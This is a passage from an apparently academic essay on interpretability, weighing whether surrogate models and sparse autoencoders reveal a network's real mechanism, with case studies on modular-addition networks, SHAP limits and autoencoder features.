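- Benjamin Letham and colleagues (2015) built rule lists, which are short series of if-then statements, to predict strokes. The lists are about as complex as the scoring systems that doctors already use.
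- Jongbin Jung and colleagues (2017) made checklists for judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. They select a few features, fit a regression and round the weights to whole numbers. On 165,000 cases, a checklist that used only age and past failures to appear in court did as well as random forests with 64 features.

Only the diabetes tree is a surrogate in the sense of a model fitted to another model's outputs. The rule lists and checklists were fitted to data about patients and defendants. They match the accuracy of opaque models, but fidelity requires matching a model's outputs. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each right 80% of the time may agree on only 60% of cases, if they are never wrong on the same case. Jung's result is a good reason to replace the random forest with a checklist, as Rudin would recommend, but we learn little from it about how the forest treats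 a particular defendant.

### Why resemblance is not enough

Many philosophers think a model represents its target because the two are alike. The strictest version of this view requires isomorphism, where their parts match one to one and stand in the same relations. Páez thinks surrogates cannot meet this standard or the looser one of similarity, because a surrogate and its target may be different kinds of algorithm and may use different features.

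Páez also doubts that surrogates are idealizations. Scientists make Galilean idealizations when a full calculation is too hard, and they hope to put the detail back later, but putting all the detail back into a surrogate would turn it into the opaque model it was supposed to clarify. Aristotelian idealizations, like the minimalist ones in Sullivan's framework, keep only the difference-makers. Páez thinks there is only one correct set of difference-makers, and he objects that a fitting procedure can produce many equally accurate surrogates with different features and weights, which is known as the Rashomon effect.

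Páez's second objection, that there is no known ground truth to check surrogates against, is weaker than he intends, because anyone who can run the network can check them against it. If one tree splits on income and an equally faithful tree splits on postcode, a developer can change each field and see whether the network's output changes.

Páez concludes that representation involves a user as well as a model and a target. Boge and Mosig's *Put it to the Test* (2025) illustrates this with a model ship, which represents a real ship for the scientists who experiment on it but may be just a toy to a child. Similarly, a tree represents a network because its maker intends people to use it that way.

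The philosopher Tarja Knuuttila has pointed out that such accounts don't explain how anyone learns from a model if a user's intentions are all that make it one. Páez accepts this, and holds that intentions settle what the tree is a model of, while its value comes from helping people use the network successfully.

### Understanding as an ability

The philosopher Henk de Regt describes a student who knows that carbon dioxide causes global warming but doesn't understand the warming, because she can't connect the two through anything like the greenhouse effect. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski describe the understanding she lacks as an ability to say what would have happened if things had been different, and how to bring about a different result. An examiner can test this ability without guessing what someone is thinking.

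Páez applies this to AI by setting two conditions for the user and two for the surrogate. The user must grasp which features matter in the model and how combinations of them affect its output. She must also connect the inputs and outputs to things in the world, for instance by recognising that a code on a form stands for a disease. The surrogate must approximate the target reasonably well, and user studies must show that people can interpret it. A short tree therefore does not qualify as a toy surrogate just because its maker finds it simple.

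He also argues that people need a global surrogate before they can make sense of local explanations. A LIME explanation covers one decision and gives the user no general rule for the next one. With a decision tree as the surrogate, she can follow a different branch and see what the tree would output. But she can apply that result to the network only if the two agree on that branch too.

### The case for dropping "explanation"

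In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez proposes that the field should aim at "understandable AI" and stop promising explanations. His main opponents are Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher, who argued in 2021 that neural networks are as explainable as anything else in science. On their view, added complexity may make an explanation harder to follow but never stops it from being an explanation. One of the accounts of explanation they use is Hempel's, which explains an event by deriving it from laws and particular conditions. For an image classifier, the weights and architecture take the place of the laws, the pixel values are the conditions, and the label is derived from them.

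Páez replies that their thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if the "explanation" is just whatever in fact produced the output, known or unknown. It is false if it means that someone can always give a true account of what produced the output. He offers three main reasons:

1. Hempel's laws have to be general, but a list of weights only records particular facts about one custom-made device.
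2. The network transforms its inputs through so many nonlinear steps that nobody can interpret the weights in terms of the original features.
3. Many settings of the weights would predict equally well, and the hidden layers are inaccessible, so nobody can verify which setting produced the output.

The third reason is mistaken about any network whose weights are available, because a developer can read the weights from a file even though the training data may not determine them. The second is about how hard the derivation is to understand, which Erasmus and his co-authors had already set aside. The first is better, though Páez weakens it by saying earlier in the chapter that trained models resemble laws of nature because they cover infinitely many inputs.

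His proposal has a simpler justification. Someone could have the complete derivation, with its billions of numbers, and still have to run the network to find out what it would do with a slightly different picture. If that derivation is an explanation, then most users need something else. This is a good reason to aim at understanding, but it doesn't show that networks are unexplainable. Renaming the field also doesn't help a regulator who wants to know which parts of the network produce its decisions.

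### What user studies have found

Researchers have often neglected the tests this view requires. Counterfactual explanations describe changes to an input that would alter the decision, and Mark Keane and colleagues found in 2021 that only 36 of 117 papers evaluating them included a user study. The experiments Páez cites are several years old and give surrogates mixed support.

In 2009, Brian Lim and colleagues found that rules taken from decision trees gave users better understanding and more trust than counterfactual explanations did. In the 2017 diabetes study, Bastani and colleagues asked people to work out counterfactuals and identify high-risk groups, using either the extracted tree or a rule list. People with the tree answered more of the questions about high-risk groups correctly.

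Later results were less encouraging. Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a network, and found that they gave people "very limited help" in predicting its output for new pictures. Jasper van der Waa and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations helped people identify the factor that decided a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. Compared with no explanation, rules helped people identify the factor but not predict the advice, and counterfactual explanations helped with neither.

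The last result is awkward for Páez because he favours rules as explanations. The participants could identify what had mattered, but they were no better at the kind of inference he treats as the mark of understanding. All four studies also predate the AI systems now in use, so they are weak evidence about what people can do with a surrogate for a current system.

In such experiments, the correct answers have to come from the network, because a test marked against the surrogate would only show that people can read the surrogate. The results also need a sensible baseline. If a network approves 85 of 100 applicants, someone who always guesses "approve" will be right 85 times. Someone who perfectly applies a surrogate with 90% fidelity will be right 90 times, only five more.

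Trust is a poor substitute for either measure. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani (2020) found in a user study with domain experts that even high-fidelity explanations can mislead people into trusting a problematic black box. A surrogate that relies on postcodes when the classifier relies on race could mislead its users this way.

### Using explanations to make discoveries

Scientists often want to use a model to understand the world, and may care about the model itself only as a means to that end. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* argues that approximate explanations can help them do so, under two principles. "Mediated understanding" means that scientists learn by combining a model's behaviour, a method for interpreting it, knowledge of the subject and new evidence. "Bounded factivity" means that an explanation may simplify as long as scientists state its limits and test its implications.

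The paper's example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues (2024). They trained models on stained sections of human pancreas and used several methods to find what the models relied on. Researchers have usually concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin. The best model relied instead on two other kinds of hormone-producing cell and on nerve structures. The highlighted regions also led the team to measure the distance between fat cells and the islets, the clusters that contain the hormone-producing cells. The islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells, after adjustment for age, sex and body mass index.

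That measurement supports a claim about tissue, and would do so even if the methods had misdescribed the model. It doesn't show that nearby fat cells damage the islets, since the disease could also change the tissue around them. The paper acknowledges that its defence rests mainly on this one case.

Boge and Mosig make testing a requirement. They want every explanation that scientists draw from such methods to yield predictions that could fail, and they adopt a measure of how well a hypothesis $H$ explains new evidence $E$. Leaving out the background evidence, it is:

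$$\mathcal{E}(E,H)=\frac{P(H\mid E)-P(H\mid \neg E)}{P(H\mid E)+P(H\mid \neg E)}$$

The measure runs from −1 to 1. A good test uses evidence $E$ that $H$ explains well and whose absence a rival hypothesis would explain. Suppose $H$ has only one rival and the two start out equally likely. If $E$ has a probability of 0.9 under $H$ and 0.1 under the rival, $H$ scores 0.8 and the rival −0.8. Observing $E$ then raises the probability of $H$ from 50% to 90%.

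Their best case comes from pharmacology. Christian Feldmann and colleagues (2021) trained random forests to distinguish molecules that act on two particular proteins from those that act on only one. They used Shapley values, the quantities that SHAP estimates, to find which structural features mattered most. In some molecules, the important features together formed caffeine. The forests misclassified nearly all of the few molecules that contained caffeine but acted on only one protein, which also suggests that the forests relied on caffeine.

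This raised the hypothesis that caffeine causes the double effect in some molecules, but the pattern could also have been peculiar to the sample. Feldmann's team searched the literature and found a 2008 study in which other molecules containing caffeine also acted on two proteins. Boge and Mosig conclude that a connection with caffeine is the only reasonable explanation left. That seems too strong, because the 2008 molecules may have shared other features. A comparison with similar molecules that lack caffeine, which Boge and Mosig suggest, would better test whether caffeine is the cause.

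### Is success in the eye of the user?

If a surrogate only has to satisfy its users, a comforting falsehood could be accepted as an explanation. Räz argues that explanations may lose objectivity by depending too much on the person who receives them or by departing too far from the facts. He thinks neither threat is entirely avoidable. The full history of a model's output would be too long for anyone to grasp, so people have to leave things out or distort them.

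Some dependence on the audience is harmless. Räz points out that "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam rather than someone else ate it, or why he chose the apple over some other food. The context determines which question someone is asking, but not which answer is true. Similarly, an applicant may care only about small changes to her income, but whether a particular change would reverse the decision depends on the network, not on how satisfied she is with the answer.

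Whether users draw correct inferences is therefore a matter of fact, and a method can fail this standard even when its users feel well informed. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* cites a 2024 proof by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues that widely used methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer a network's behaviour.

This standard also limits the second threat, because a surrogate that is false about the network's workings can still support true conclusions about its outputs. Páez doubts that understanding requires truth, partly because many claims about what would have happened are impossible to verify. He concedes more than he has to. Verification is a serious problem for such claims about the climate or the economy, but a developer can check them for a network by running it.

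It is harder to decide how much to tell people about a surrogate's faults. Räz notes that a simplified explanation can mislead a layperson who doesn't know what it leaves out, but listing every omission may overwhelm her. An expert could explain the differences between the surrogate and the original model that matter to her, though this would take more resources. Sullivan's framework, which starts by specifying what an explanation is for, would at least help the expert choose which differences to mention.

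### Which purposes a surrogate can serve

Páez goes through the people involved with the diabetes classifier, from its developers to the patients it assesses, and argues that nearly all of them could benefit from the extracted tree. Their purposes make different demands:

| Purpose | What a tested surrogate can contribute | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| A patient wants a lower risk score | Changes that would lower it | Medical evidence that those changes also lower her risk of disease |
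| A doctor decides whether to rely on a score | The main features behind the scores | The classifier's accuracy for similar patients |
| An auditor looks for unlawful criteria | Features to investigate | Runs of the classifier with those features changed |
| A developer wants to repair a fault | Signs of the fault in the outputs | Knowledge of the parts that cause it |
| An engineer wants to predict the effect of removing a part | Nothing about the part itself | Knowledge of the parts and how they interact |

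Páez agrees that surrogates are inadequate for developers who want to work on a model's algorithm or hardware. In some other cases, Rudin's remedy of using a readable model from the start may work. Räz cites results suggesting that such models can match black boxes on tabular data. A bank or hospital that can use a readable model has little reason to build a surrogate, but a patient or applicant usually has no say in which model it uses.

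Boge and Mosig use the history of scurvy to show why explanations matter. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy later gave every sailor a daily ration. Yet the remedy kept failing for more than a century, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper tubes or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody could explain the failures until chemists identified vitamin C. A surrogate's users face a similar problem when a developer retrains or compresses the network. They can retest the surrogate to see whether it still works, but they can't use it to predict which changes will make it fail.

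## Whether a close fit shows which mechanism is at work

To predict which changes to a network will make a surrogate fail, people who rely on the surrogate need to know something about how the network works. A close fit may not be enough to learn this, because a simple model could match the network on every case anyone has tried and still work differently.

Different procedures can compute the same function, as the two-out-of-three circuit and its adding model do. Philosophers say the behaviour underdetermines the mechanism.

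*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the statistical concept of identifiability to explanation. An explanatory task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation answers the chosen queries best. If several explanations tie for best, a researcher should report all of them, because picking one adds a claim that the data don't support. More precise measurements of the same kind would not break the tie.

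A defender of close fits can reply that the rival procedures are artificial. Philosophers can always invent another procedure with the same outputs, but training might reliably lead networks to one natural solution, and a simple model that fits well might be a good guess at that solution. Researchers have tested this idea on small networks, using a well-understood task.

### Two ways to add on a circle

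In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 is 1, because 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Their networks added modulo 59, so there were 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers to add.

Many of the trained networks place the numbers around a circle, representing $a$ by the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$. An ordinary clock face has 12 in place of 59 and $k = 1$, so neighbouring numbers are 30° apart.

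The "clock" algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. It does this by multiplying coordinates, since $\cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb = \cos w(a+b)$. Transformers can multiply with their attention mechanism, which sets how much each input counts depending on the others. The network then gives every candidate answer $c$ a score and picks the highest:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c)$$

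The "pizza" algorithm instead takes the midpoint of the two points, which lies somewhere inside the circle. A 12-hour clock face shows why this helps:

| Pair | Sum modulo 12 | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0°, 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | 150°, 240° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 300°, 90° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 30°, 210° | none | 0 |
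| 2 and 8 | 10 | 60°, 240° | none | 0 |

All three pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, although one midpoint is on the opposite side. Doubling either 15° or 195° gives the position of 1 o'clock, because 390° is a full turn plus 30°. So the network only has to find which pair of opposite "pizza slices" the midpoint falls in. It can double the angle without multiplying, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is roughly equal to $\cos 2t$, and its ordinary units can easily compute absolute values. The score is approximately:

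$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is the same for every candidate $c$, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest unless it is zero. It is zero for exact opposites such as 1 and 7, and the algorithm then cannot distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Modulo 59 there are no exact opposites, so in theory the two formulas give the same answer to all 3,481 questions. But for the most nearly opposite pairs, the factor is only about 0.03, and a little noise could make the answer wrong. The networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different values of $k$, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

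### The tests that separate them

Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they held constant. Both gave the right answer every time, so the researchers needed other measurements to tell them apart.

They called one of these distance irrelevance. If $L_{a,b}$ is the score of the correct answer for the pair $(a,b)$, then:

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{59}\sum_{d}\operatorname{std}\,(L_{a,b}\ \text{with}\ a-b=d)}{\operatorname{std}\,(L_{a,b}\ \text{over all pairs})}$$

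In the pizza formula, the correct answer's score depends only on the difference between the two numbers. It therefore hardly varies among pairs with the same difference, and $q$ is close to 0. In the clock formula, the score does not depend on that difference.

Another measurement, gradient symmetricity, compares how a small shift in the first number's point changes a score with how a small shift in the second's does. A network that begins by averaging the points should respond the same way to both shifts.

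| Measurement | Constant attention ("pizza") | Ordinary attention ("clock") |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 100% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |
| Correct answers using only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

When the researchers left the pizza network with a single circle, it answered only 32.8% of the questions correctly, and it got none right for certain differences between the two numbers.

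A good fit to the scores would have been less informative than these tests. For the pizza network reduced to one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, but the clock formula still explained about 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) finds the same overlap in artificial data, where a clock-type formula explains 81% of the variance in pure pizza scores and a pizza-type formula explains 81% in pure clock scores. A researcher who had considered only the clock formula could have taken 75% or 81% as good support for it. Measuring how much more variance the rival formula explains is more informative. In the networks that *Grokking Can Be Steered* examines, adding the pizza terms to the clock formula explains at most another 0.12% of the variance, compared with 19% for artificial pizza scores.

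Zhong and colleagues trained all the networks on the same data. As they increased the strength of attention from zero to full, the networks moved from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did.

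These results undermine the reply that training leads to one natural solution. They also show a problem with preferring the simplest model that fits. Most people would find the clock algorithm simpler because they already know how to read a clock. But a network without working attention has no easy way to multiply, so the pizza algorithm is simpler for it to learn.

### One algorithm after all?

Two papers from 2025 challenge this reading. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are both versions of a more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

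A prime such as 59 can't be split up like this, but the networks do something similar. Each group of neurons uses one circle and gives high scores to answers that lie close together on it. The network adds the groups' scores, and only the right answer scores highly in every group. McCracken and colleagues prove that a network needs only a few circles for this. By their formula, when the modulus is 59, five random values of $k$ give at least a 90% chance that the right answer leads every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus of 590, seven are enough. In the networks they trained, the number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

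On this account, the clock and the pizza still carry out the shared strategy in different ways. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. The example therefore still holds at the more detailed level.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the pure clock does not arise in ordinary training. They took Zhong and colleagues' two published networks and examined all the first-layer neurons that followed the same circle. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the group's activity, and the points formed a filled disc, as midpoints would, whereas a clock would have put them on the rim. They then trained hundreds of other networks and found that neurons responded most strongly to very similar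 pairs of numbers whether or not the network had ordinary attention.

This is good evidence that the "clock" network is less of a clock than its name suggests, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of network are the same. In measurements by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, gradient symmetricity still differs greatly between the two groups, although it doesn't classify every network correctly. They also found that some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention respond partly to the sum of the two numbers, which is what a clock would compute.

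Later work has not settled the matter. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) lists the addition of angles, the pizza algorithm and the approximate remainder theorem as algorithms that models learn. *Grokking Can Be Steered* still applies the 2023 test and reports a distance irrelevance of at least 0.976 for every network, far from the values expected for the pizza algorithm.

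The two formulas still compute the same function, so the argument from underdetermination stands, but it is now doubtful whether ordinary training produces both in pure form. The researchers in this dispute can already read every weight in these networks, so a closer fit to the answers would not help them. They disagree partly because they describe the computation at different levels of detail.

### Who needs to know the difference

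Either formula is enough for an interventionist who wants to explain why the network answered 1, because both correctly predict what happens if someone changes the 10 to an 11. A mechanist who wants to know how the network adds needs to know which formula it uses, if it uses either.

On the idealization view, someone could offer the clock as a deliberately false model of a pizza network. This seems reasonable while the network is intact, because the factor the clock leaves out never changes the answer. The clock would be a bad idealization of the network with only one circle, because that factor then determines which questions the network gets wrong.

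A pragmatist would say that whether the mechanism matters depends on what the user plans to do. Someone who only wants sums can ignore it. An engineer who wants to shrink the network to its three main circles needs to know which mechanism it uses, because the clock network would lose no accuracy, while the pizza network would get almost 9% of its answers wrong.

### How closely surrogates fit in practice

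Most surrogates are far from a perfect fit, so they don't establish even which function the black box computes. Sullivan cites an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2019) in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. Craven and Shavlik's trees did better on the heart-disease data, though figures from different networks and data sets are hard to compare.

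Still, many different sets of answers would give an 85% match. If a network answers yes or no in 20 cases, 1,351 sets of answers match it in at least 17. Each set could come from many different mechanisms, so an imperfect fit leaves us unsure what the network does as well as how it does it. Sullivan reports that Lakkaraju and her co-authors themselves argued that even high fidelity isn't enough.

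### When explanations disagree

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists and compared popular methods of explaining a network, including LIME and SHAP, on tables, text and pictures. They found that the methods often disagree, though they should mostly agree if a good fit identified the mechanism. One measure of agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two methods have in common. If one method ranks income, debt and age highest and another ranks income, postcode and debt highest, they agree on two features out of three. Practitioners who met such conflicts often used rules of thumb to choose between the explanations.

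Two explanations can differ and both be correct if they make different comparisons. Suppose a network's score rises with income up to 30,000 and then stays flat, and an applicant earns 50,000. A LIME model fitted to small changes around her income would give income a weight of zero, because none of those changes affects her score. SHAP would give it a positive value if the background applicants earn 10,000, because replacing her income with theirs would lower the score.

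A developer should check whether two explanation methods measure the same thing before she treats their disagreement as an error. If they do, she can run the network to see which is right. Agreement between them doesn't prove that they are right, because people can manipulate such methods so that they leave out a feature the network relies on.

### What an attribution cannot settle

The impossibility result by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) concerns methods that divide a prediction among the input features. It rests on three assumptions:

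- The method is complete, so its values add up to the difference between the network's output and its average output for the background cases.
- The method is linear, so the values for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate values.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that bend sharply, as neural networks can.

SHAP is complete and linear. LIME's weights need not add up in this way, so the result does not automatically apply to it.

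Models with one input $x$ show why such a method can fail. Let the background value be 0 and the case to be explained be $x = 1$. Completeness requires the method to give $x$ the value $f(1) - f(0)$, however the model behaves at other inputs. Suppose one model outputs $x$, while another rises from 0 to 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5 and then falls at a constant rate, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. The method gives $x$ a value of 1 in both models, but raising $x$ to 1.1 raises the first model's output to 1.1 and lowers the second's to 0.8.

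Someone who knows only that the value is 1 cannot tell whether a small increase in $x$ would raise or lower the output. She could tell if she also knew that the model was a straight line, so the assumption about rich models matters. The proof shows what can happen in such a class and does not measure how often SHAP misleads people about ordinary networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* still lists these results among the known limits of attribution methods. The easy remedy in this example is to run the model at 1.1.

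### Agreement that ends with the familiar data

Rival models that agree on the available data can give very different answers on other data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Dan Friedman and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on strings of balanced brackets and on computer code, then simplified the networks' internal representations by reducing the number of dimensions or grouping similar states. The simplified models matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input, but less well on systematically different inputs, such as brackets nested more deeply than in training.

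For example, a model that tracks at most four levels of nesting will agree perfectly with one that can count to any depth until a string has five levels. Friedman and his co-authors built their simplified models from the networks' own representations. A surrogate fitted only to outputs has even less to keep it close to the network on new data.

### Testing under changed conditions

Defenders of surrogates can accept all this and reply that surrogates should also be tested on unfamiliar data. If a surrogate also predicts the network's outputs for more deeply nested brackets, or for applicants from a new district, it has passed tests that many rival models would fail. If each wrong model has an even chance of passing each test, only about 1 in 32 of them would remain after five independent tests.

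This is a good reply, and it agrees with a result in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. If at least one admissible explanation answers every query exactly, adding queries can rule out rival explanations that fit perfectly but cannot introduce new ones. Developers should test surrogates this way whenever they expect a network to receive new kinds of input.

But a rival that computes the same function is certain to pass every test of this kind. In modular addition, no new inputs are left to try, because the networks have already answered all 3,481 questions. Zhong and colleagues made progress with three other tests, which used the scores behind the answers, nudged the points that represent the numbers, and removed circles. The scores are still outputs, so a surrogate's maker can often use them without looking inside the network, but the other two tests change something inside it.

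A surrogate that only summarises outputs does not predict what happens when a researcher changes the network's interior. But the claim that the clock formula is the network's mechanism implies that if she removes two of the three circles, the errors should not depend on the difference between the two numbers. This test could reveal that the claim is wrong when the answers alone would not, and passing it would give the claim real support. The claim would still have to be compared with other accounts of the network's interior, since several of those can also fit the evidence equally well.

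## Whether the parts named by mechanistic interpretability exist in the network

The problem with surrogates also arises in mechanistic interpretability, even though its researchers look inside the network. A large network has far too many weights for anyone to read a mechanism off them directly, and the most popular tools fit a second, simpler model to the network's internal activity. A researcher who then says that the network contains a feature for Albert Einstein makes the same ontic commitment as someone who offers a surrogate tree as a mechanism. Even if the fit is excellent, the feature may exist only in the fitted model, much as Hodgkin and Huxley's equations could succeed whether or not their gating particles existed.

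### Four conditions and two kinds of faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept this commitment openly. They define the field as the search for explanations of neural networks that meet four conditions:

- The explanation is model-level, so it concerns the network itself and leaves out the software around it, such as search tools or the procedure that picks each word.
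- It is ontic, which means that the things it names exist. Someone who says that the aether pushed a pen off a desk fails this condition, because there is no aether.
- It is causal-mechanistic, so it follows the causes step by step without a gap. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" names real things but skips the steps.
- It is falsifiable, so it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

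They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness in explanations. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, so it is much the same as fidelity. Explanatory faithfulness also covers the steps in between. It is the extent to which, over a given set of inputs, the activations $s_i$ that the explanation implies at each layer $i$ closely match the network's activations $x_i$.

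Many bad surrogates would fail the second standard. The adding model of the two-out-of-three circuit, for example, fails because it has no values to compare with the circuit's AND gates.

Yet a model can match every step and still get the mechanism wrong. Suppose a model keeps the circuit's three AND gates but replaces the final OR gate with a parity gate, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are on. OR and parity differ only when exactly two AND gates are on, which never happens in the intact circuit, so the model matches the circuit at every gate for all eight inputs. But if an engineer forces one AND gate to 0 and switches on all three inputs, the other two AND gates are on, so the circuit outputs 1 and the parity model predicts 0.

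By the definition above, the parity model is perfectly faithful. Later in the paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a stronger requirement, that the explanation's causal structure be faithful to the network's at each stage. This requirement rules out the parity model, but comparing activations on ordinary inputs cannot show whether an explanation meets it.

Matching activations can also be too easy a test for an explanation, because a complete record of the network's calculation for one input matches them all exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such a record is usually neither concise nor illuminating. Researchers want a shorter explanation in terms of the concepts the network has learned, and they have to fit a model to get one.

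### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers first hoped that single neurons would be the parts they needed. Many neurons, however, respond to several unrelated things. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activity of many neurons as a combination of a few "features". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the standard design:

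1. Researchers run a large collection of text through a language model and record the activations at one place inside it. Each record $\mathbf{x}$ is a list of $n$ numbers.
2. An encoder turns $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer list of $m$ numbers, $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{enc}})$. The function $\sigma$ allows no negative values and sets most entries to zero. Each entry is called a latent.
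3. A decoder rebuilds the activations as $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}$, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their values.
4. Training adjusts both matrices to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))$$

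The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many latents, so a larger $\lambda$ gives sparser codes but a worse reconstruction. In one common version, $S$ is the sum of the latents' values. Another version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each input.

This procedure gives the autoencoder no information about what a feature means. Afterwards, people or another language model read the passages on which a latent is most active and describe what those passages have in common.

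Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't test whether the network uses the kind of features the method looks for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses the method has already assumed that features are sparse (few are active at once) and linear (activations are sums of directions). TopK also assumes that a feature is seldom both weakly active and important. These may be good assumptions about language, but they can fail. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a cluster of latents for the days of the week formed a circle. An autoencoder can only build a circle out of several directions, which a researcher might mistake for separate parts.

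A standard check on the result is to replace $\mathbf{x}$ with $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and let the language model continue running. Leask and colleagues did this with autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They compared how much this worsened the model's predictions with how much setting the activations to zero did. The smallest autoencoder, with 768 latents, avoided 91.5% of the damage from zeroing, and the largest, with 98,304, avoided 98%. This is a good behavioural result, but it doesn't show that the latents are the units in which GPT-2 computes.

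### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

If the latents were the network's own units, autoencoders of different sizes should learn the same ones. Leask and colleagues tested whether there is a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

Researchers moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. A latent that improved the reconstruction captured information the smaller autoencoder had missed, while one that worsened it duplicated information already covered. As a shortcut, they sorted the latents by how closely their directions matched those in the smaller autoencoder. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the autoencoder half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

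Larger autoencoders add missing features, but they also merge features that smaller ones keep apart, because the penalty is lower when fewer latents are active. Suppose a network represents colour and shape by separate directions. Six latents are enough for three colours and three shapes, and a blue square activates two of them. An autoencoder with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so a blue square activates only one.

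Suppose $S$ is the sum of the latents' values, "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for a blue square is their sum, which has length $\sqrt{2}$. Separate latents for blue and square would each have the value 1, giving a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "blue square" latent, whose direction also has length 1, would need a value of $\sqrt{2}$, giving a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the combined latent even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

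To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, which had 49,152 latents. The second had 2,304 latents and used an average of four of them to describe each direction. It broke down the latent for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The new latents explained 55% of the variance in the original directions. In a test on 1,000 of the original latents, a language model that was given only descriptions of the new latents that made up each one picked the right original out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

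Much of each direction remains unexplained, and Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders. Still, they make a strong case against treating the list of latents as an inventory of the network's parts. They advise researchers to try autoencoders of several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

The case against the features themselves is weaker. A latent could be real and also divisible, just as biologists count a potassium channel as a part even though it has four subunits. A more serious problem arises if a part's boundaries change with the dictionary size, because Craver's conditions require independent methods to detect the same part.

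### Interpretable features in networks that learned nothing

A feature might seem real if people can say what it stands for. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on networks that had no learned features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the trained model and on several randomised versions of it. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the original weights. Another kept the original embeddings, the vectors that represent words and parts of words, and randomised the rest. A third was the model before training. For comparison, they also fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word's embedding, so that the same word had a different vector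 each time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder, and a language model wrote a description of each one. They scored each description by how well a language model could use it to identify which marked words in a set of passages activated the latent.

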